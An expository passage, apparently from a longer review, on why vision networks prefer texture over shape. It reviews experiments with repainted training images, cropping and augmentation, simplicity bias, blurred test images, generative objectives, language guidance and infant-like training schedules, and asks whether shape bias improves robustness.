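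Part of this difference comes from the task. Zhou and Firestone note that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it, as when a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A standard classifier cannot make this distinction because it has to choose one of its labels. A conversational model can reply that a picture shows an abstract pattern, so researchers could test such a model without forcing it to name an object.

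Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher changes spread thinly over every pixel, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They suggest that the limits of human eyes and computer screens may be the reason, since some of these changes are too small to alter any displayed pixel. That would make such pictures a poor test of how people recognise objects. But the network's rule would be no more like the human one, because the network still changes its answer in response to information that people do not have.

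### Naming the rule in advance

Networks generalise only partly in the directions people did not intend, and sometimes only one network does. VGG-16 lost some accuracy on scrambled photographs, networks trained only on fragile patterns did much worse than normal ones, and most images that fooled either AlexNet or GoogLeNet did not fool the other.

A deeper problem is that one can describe any failure as success under another rule. If a network labels every noisy picture "bottle", one could say that it failed on noise or that it generalised perfectly using the rule "noise means bottle". In the extreme case, the rule is "whatever this network answers". If that counts as a rule, every network follows its own without error, and saying that a network generalised in an unintended direction explains nothing.

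The claim becomes testable when somebody names the rule first and uses it to predict new results. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The researchers eventually suspected that the rats were smelling the paint, and when they controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. "The rats used smell" is an explanation because it predicted that the rats would fail once smell no longer helped.

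By this standard, some of the evidence about networks is strong. The hypothesis that the classifier of stars and moons relies on position correctly predicts that its accuracy will fall to chance when the shapes move. The proposal that adversarial changes contain predictive patterns implies that a network could learn to recognise cats from pictures that look like dogs, which few people would have expected without the proposal.

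The argument explains less about other failures. Geirhos and colleagues also attribute errors from noise and small shifts to changes in the cues that networks use. But nobody identified in advance a cue that would make a network label noisy images "bottle", and subsampling explains much of the effect of one-pixel shifts without assuming that the network learned a different rule. A network trained on one kind of noise performed at chance on another, which looks more like a failure to generalise than generalisation in an unintended direction. "Wrong direction" describes failures involving texture, background and position well, because researchers can remove or swap each cue and check the prediction.

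### When the human direction is not the goal

Ordinary training rewards the use of any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon, since people decide which changes should count as small. In their view, adversarial training imposes a human preference on the network, which can lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

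For some tasks, the features people use are clearly the wrong standard. For example, a network that identifies which generator made an image relies on traces in the fine detail. Training it to ignore everything people ignore would probably make it discard some useful evidence.

A pattern can be predictive and invisible to people without being valuable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) compares the findings of Zhou and Firestone with those of Ilyas and colleagues, and calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. Such a theory would have to separate patterns that belong to the objects from patterns that come from how someone made or collected the pictures. A fine texture in a tumour and a metal token on an X-ray might both improve accuracy on a test set, but only the texture is likely to help at another hospital. A pattern that an attacker can reverse without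 anyone noticing is also a poor basis for a decision that somebody has a reason to manipulate.

The right direction of generalisation also depends on what makes an answer correct. For everyday objects, the correct label depends on how people use the word. If nobody who looks carefully at a picture can see a guitar in it, "guitar" is the wrong label, however confident the network is. For a medical scan, a biopsy or the later course of the disease can show whether a diagnosis was correct. A network may then be right to use a pattern that no radiologist can see, if the pattern still predicts the outcome at hospitals that supplied none of the training images.

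## What in training decides which cues a network uses

A training set usually allows several rules that work about equally well, as with the stars and moons. Which rule the network learns depends on the training images, how the training program alters them, what the network has to predict, and which cues are easiest to learn. Researchers have varied these factors separately and mostly measured the effect by shape bias. Shape bias can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising textures, so experiments that report other measures too are more informative.

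### Photographs repainted in random styles

To test whether the training images cause the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture carries almost no information about the class. They repainted each photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, so one lemur might get the brushwork of a seascape and the next that of a portrait. They used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one used to make the cue-conflict images, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on the cue-conflict images just by adapting to the quirks of one method. Training on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

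The table shows how often the right class was among the top five answers. The first word in each heading is the kind of picture used in training, and the second is the kind used in testing:

| Network | Photos → photos | Photos → repainted | Repainted → repainted | Repainted → photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
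| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on photographs mostly failed on repainted pictures, but one trained on repainted pictures did well on photographs, slightly better than on new repainted pictures. We would expect this if the first network relied on cues that repainting destroys and the second on cues that both kinds of picture contain.

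The BagNets, which add up votes from small patches, test whether repainting removed the local cues. With the smallest patches, accuracy fell from 70% to 10%, while ResNet-50 lost only 14 points. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to combine information over long distances. This conclusion is too strong, because the BagNet with 33-pixel patches still reached 48.9%, about a hundred times the rate for guessing. Small contours evidently remain after repainting, and a network can use them without the overall shape. This may be why training on repainted pictures helped so little with visual anagrams.

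The design of convolutional networks allows them to learn large shapes. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. They trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 named the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from less data and in less time.

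### Cropping, colour and blur

Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping, a standard training technique, leads networks to favour texture. To get more variety from each photograph, training programs cut out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of it and enlarge this to full size. In the average ImageNet class, the object fills about 36% of the picture, so the smallest crops can show at most 22% of the object (8/36). Such a crop loses most of a dog's outline but may still show plenty of fur.

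They trained four networks with random crops and again with crops from the centre of each picture:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

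Replacing random crops with centre crops raised shape bias in every network but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3 to 9 points. Developers who choose training methods by ImageNet accuracy will therefore tend to keep random crops, and their networks will keep some of the preference for texture.

Hermann and colleagues also changed the appearance of the training pictures. The next table follows a ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. The third and fourth columns give the share of all cue-conflict images on which the network named the shape or the texture:

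| Training | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
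| + changes to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network, trained without any repainted pictures, named the shape more than three times as often as the standard one. Its higher shape bias therefore reflects better use of shape and not just trouble with textures. Quarter turns, however, left shape bias at 19.4%, and blanking out rectangles raised it only to 21.4%.

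### What the network has to predict

ImageNet's labels might themselves encourage the use of texture, since a network that has to distinguish many breeds of dog with similar outlines needs to use their coats. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared ordinary training with methods that don't use labels. After each kind of training, they froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels, so that every network could name classes. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s:

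| Training of the convolutional layers | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Predict how far the picture was rotated | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| Match altered copies of a picture (Exemplar) | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% |
| Generate pictures and encode them (BigBiGAN) | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% |
| Match altered copies of a picture (SimCLR) | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
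| Predict the label, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% |

SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the methods without labels, but a network trained with labels and the same image alterations scored higher. The alterations therefore seem to matter more than the training task. Training to predict rotation raised shape bias by ten points, mainly because the network became worse at recognising textures. It named the shape hardly more often than before.

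Network design also had a small effect. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three CORnet networks, modelled on the primate visual system, had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%.

A network that classifies images by texture may still hold information about shape in its inner layers. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a single layer of weights to predict either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image from an inner layer's responses. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they could predict shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would score 6.25%. Shape accuracy fell in later layers, so the final layers discard much of the shape information.

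This does not establish that ImageNet training taught the networks about shape. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) applied the same technique to an AlexNet with random weights and could identify both the large and the small letters in the letter pictures more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random filters evidently preserve a lot of information about a picture, whether or not the network uses it.

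### A preference for simple cues

When several cues predict the label equally well, training tends to favour the simplest, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied it with artificial data for which they could define simplicity exactly. A small example has two measurements, either of which separates the classes perfectly:

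| | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | +1 | 0 |
| Class B | −1 | −1 or +1 |

One cut at zero is enough for the first measurement. The second needs two cuts, for instance at −0.5 and +0.5, because class A lies between the two values of class B. Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. By this definition, the first measurement is simpler.

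A classifier that used both would be harder to mislead. If it uses only the first measurement, every example lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The nearest examples of opposite classes, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 1), are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would leave 1.12 on each side. The advantage grows with the number of cues. With 49 measurements of the second kind instead of one, the distance would be

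√(2² + 49 × 1²) / 2 ≈ 3.6

Networks trained on such data nevertheless used only the simplest cue. Shah and colleagues proved this for a small network with one hidden layer and confirmed it in experiments with larger ones. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled the values of one cue among the examples so that it no longer matched the labels. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simplest cue, but did not change when they shuffled all the others at once.

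The result was the same with pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. The networks learned to use the digit and ignored the vehicle.

In one dataset, the networks relied on the simple measurement even though it was uninformative for 10% of the examples and any of the complex measurements would have allowed perfect accuracy. A rule based on the simple measurement alone has to guess on that 10% and is right 95% of the time overall. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy on in-distribution tests too. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks removed the bias on these datasets.

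### Whether texture is the simpler cue

Nobody has measured the simplicity of texture or shape in photographs, so the idea that texture bias arises because texture is simpler remains an assumption. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

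Hermann and Lampinen found the opposite preference in a simpler setting. They generated pictures that combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and made two of these properties predict the label perfectly. They measured how well they could identify each property from the trained network's inner layers. Colour was much easier to identify than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier than texture when those two did. The order was the same in AlexNet and ResNet-50.

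The order also matched how easily the researchers could identify each property in an untrained network. Training sometimes made the less favoured property harder to identify, even though that property predicted the label perfectly. In a separate experiment with strings of ones and zeros, an easy but less reliable cue could also suppress a harder, more reliable one.

Whether texture is the easier cue for a convolutional network therefore depends on the pictures and on how the training program alters them. Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their pictures, so each one showed the complete shape, while random crops of ImageNet photographs often cut part of it off. This fits the finding that cropping encourages the use of texture, although the two sets of pictures differ in many other ways.

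Simplicity is also different from coarse image content, although researchers describe both in terms of frequency. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites Rahaman and colleagues, who found that networks learn low-frequency functions first. The output of such a function changes slowly as the input changes, but it can still depend on fine detail in the picture. The paper also cites Jo and Bengio, who filtered the waves of light and dark that make up the training images. This alone radically reduced test performance, which suggests that the networks relied on surface statistics and not on the objects' structure. A network uses a frequency shortcut when it depends on particular waves because they happen to predict the class.

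### Very large models and image generators

Shape bias has also increased in some very large models whose developers used none of these special training images. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compare several of them on the 17 sets of altered pictures from 2021. Error consistency in this table is between the model and people, or among people in the first row:

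| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 72% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 78% | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, test pictures shrunk | 0.91 | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, test pictures blurred | 0.96 | 72% | 0.37 |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. It differs from smaller networks in both size and training data, so its score does not show which of the two matters.

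An image generator such as Imagen can classify a picture by adding noise to it and checking which class name best helps remove the noise. Jaini and colleagues, who tested Imagen in 2023, suggested that its high shape bias might come from learning to generate pictures or from the noise added in training.

Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, removing fine detail and much of the texture. OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.91 when they shrank its test pictures to the same size and enlarged them again. Blurring raised it to 0.96, the same as for people. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached 0.80 with blurred test pictures, slightly above the 0.78 that Jaini and colleagues got by retraining a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures.

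No weights changed in these experiments, so a network's shape bias depends on the sharpness of the test pictures as well as on its training. Imagen's shape bias of 0.99 is therefore poor evidence that learning to generate pictures makes a network use shape. Such training may still contribute, since shrinking the pictures may be only one of several causes.

Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring makes the comparison fairer, because people also lose fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. The higher error consistency supports this. But even if blurring imitates human vision well, that would not show that OpenCLIP learned to prefer shape.

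### Two objectives in one network

Comparing Imagen with a classifier changes the design, the training data and the objective all at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the objective. Their networks estimate how probable a combination of picture and class is, which splits into two parts:

log p(picture, class) = log p(class | picture) + log p(picture)

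Ordinary training improves only the network's estimate of how probable each class is given the picture. Generative training improves its estimate of how probable the picture itself is, by training it to assign higher probability to real pictures than to ones it generates.

The same class scores supply both parts, because the total that softmax divides by also measures how probable the picture is. That total was 13.09 in the cat-and-chicken example at the start, and it is about 0.136 for the strange pattern with scores of −8, −2 and −9. A network trained this way would therefore assign the first picture a probability about 96 times higher than the pattern's.

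Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven networks with different mixtures of the two objectives:

objective = α × generative part + (1 − α) × ordinary part

The researchers also rescaled the generative part during training so that neither part dominated simply because it was larger. Shape bias rose with α, and the best mixed networks came close to 0.7, well above AlexNet and ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that a patch of texture may be enough to identify a class, while a picture is probable only if its parts fit together.

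A further experiment by Chang Ortega and colleagues supports this explanation. They adjusted cue-conflict images step by step to raise the probability that the network assigned to them. This produced more shape answers in networks with α of 0.3 or more, but had almost no effect on the network with ordinary training.

Generative training thus seems to have its own effect. The ImageNet versions used compressed images to save computation, but so did the network with α = 0, so compression cannot explain the rise. However, a larger generative share makes the network worse at classification, and the purely generative network was never trained to classify, which makes its shape bias unreliable. The best α ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the test.

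### Language as a guide

Captions seem to contribute little to CLIP's success with new styles, but language might help in other ways. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested whether a language model can improve a classifier that trains on labelled pictures without captions. They tried two methods:

- In explicit guidance, a language model turns a description of each class into a list of numbers. Training then penalises the network if two pictures are much more or less alike in its features than the descriptions of their classes are.
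- In implicit guidance, part of a language model, with its weights frozen, sits between the image network and the final classifier.

If vᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of pictures i and j, and lᵢⱼ is the similarity between their class descriptions, the penalty in explicit guidance is

penalty = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (vᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ)²

for a batch of N pictures. A network that gives similar features to a leopard and a leopard-print sofa would pay a penalty, because their descriptions differ.

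Both methods shifted answers on cue-conflict images from texture towards shape. For networks trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy on renditions rose from 10.6% to 15.0% with explicit guidance and to 12.1% with implicit guidance. Explicit guidance also raised ordinary accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6%, so some of its gain on renditions may just reflect a better classifier.

The methods also helped on Waterbirds, but not by much:

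| Training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Explicit guidance | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| Implicit guidance | 46.1% | 20.2% |

Even the better method misclassified about four in five waterbirds shown on land. Gowda and colleagues used small networks and datasets for most of their experiments, so it is unclear how much language guidance would help a large model.

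Language can also influence a model after training. Gavrikov and colleagues steered the shape bias of conversational vision-language models by rewording the prompt. A test with hidden shapes shows that such instructions have limits.

### A training schedule modelled on infancy

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gave networks a similar start. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule that alters the training pictures in three ways:

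1. Blur starts strong and fades as visual acuity improves.
2. A contrast filter splits the picture into waves of light and dark and deletes those below a threshold, which falls with age.
3. Colour increases gradually, by mixing a grey copy of the picture with the coloured one.

If S is colour sensitivity, which rises from 0 to 1, the third step is

picture = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × coloured copy

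In the version meant to balance shape bias with accuracy, one pass through the training set represents two months of life, so 25 years take 150 passes. Lu and colleagues tested every network on sharp pictures in full colour, so a higher score reflects a change in the weights, unlike the gains that Wolff and colleagues got by blurring the test pictures.

On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The balanced schedule raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four points. A milder version raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%, and a stronger version raised shape bias to 0.90.

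Lu and colleagues applied the three changes separately and in combination. The contrast filter alone raised shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41 and blur with colour to 0.44. All three together raised it to 0.85 in this comparison. They conclude that earlier research paid too much attention to blur. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of contrast from that of blur, because the fine detail in photographs consists mostly of weak waves, and the contrast filter removes much of that detail when it deletes them.

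The order of the changes matters too. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the ages, the network received the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order, and it gave fewer shape answers than with the natural order. Early poor vision therefore seems to have a lasting effect that random alterations do not fully reproduce.

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a test in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on repainted pictures in 14.3%, and one trained with the strongest schedule in 36.2%. GPT-4o named the shape in 15.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama-4-Scout in 12.5%, although the prompts included an instruction to look for it. Newer models have since replaced all three. The results also show that a network can have a high shape bias on cue-conflict images and still fail to recognise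 a shape from the arrangement of its parts.

### Whether shape bias makes networks more robust

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network that uses shape should withstand distortions better, because noise and bad weather alter textures more easily than outlines. Their ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures was more accurate than an ordinary one under almost every distortion, even though it had not been trained on any of them. Training a network on both photographs and repainted pictures lowered its error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3.

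These results do not establish that shape bias was the reason. Repainting also makes the training pictures far more varied, and this variety could produce both the shape bias and the robustness. One way to tell is to look for cases in which shape bias rises for different reasons:

| Change | Shape bias | Effect on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Training on repainted pictures | 22% → 81% | better under most distortions, worse under blur |
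| Colour distortion, blur and noise in training | 19.5% → 36.1% | sketches 22.4% → 29.8% |
| Larger share of altered pictures and longer training | 48.7% → 62.2% | sketches 30.9% → 30.5% |
| Training schedule modelled on infancy | 34% → 83% | about twice as accurate under severe noise, blur and weather effects |
| Blurring OpenCLIP's test pictures | 60% → 96% | all 17 sets 78% → 72% |

In the third and fifth rows, shape bias rose greatly but robustness did not improve. Blurring the test pictures is a special case because it removes information the network could have used, but it still shows that a high shape-bias score does not by itself make a network robust. Adversarial training also more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias while making the network worse at recognising shapes.

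The exception for blur in the first row is surprising. Blur removes fine texture but leaves the overall shape, so a network that relies on shape should cope with it especially well. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

The schedule modelled on infancy is the best evidence for a link between shape bias and robustness. When Lu and colleagues tested the three changes separately, the contrast filter contributed most to both, but it could have caused the two effects independently. Mummadi and colleagues tested the link directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They found that repainting made networks more robust, but that shape bias was not the reason.

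Shape bias and robustness often rise together because the same changes to the training pictures increase both. A developer who wants a classifier to withstand noise should measure its accuracy on noisy pictures, since shape bias is a poor substitute for that measurement.

### When one shortcut replaces another

If training favours the simplest useful cue, removing that cue may lead the network to the next simplest. Two of Shah and colleagues' datasets illustrate this. The first has one measurement that separates the classes with a single cut, and others whose values alternate between the classes in five bands. Networks trained on it ignored the five-band measurements completely. In the second dataset, the simplest measurement has five bands and the many others have seven, and networks relied entirely on the five-band one.

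Similarly, networks trained on repainted pictures, where texture no longer helped, became more sensitive to blur, apparently because they used sharp edges instead. Lu and colleagues found that such a network still grouped the hidden-shape pictures mainly by scene rather than shape. Repainting a photograph leaves the layout of its background in place, so a network can keep using the surroundings as a cue during training.

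*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen a network's reliance on another. Tests that vary only the suppressed cue will miss this, so a remedy may look more successful than it is. Waterbirds, for example, cannot show whether a network that no longer uses the background has begun to rely on feather colour.
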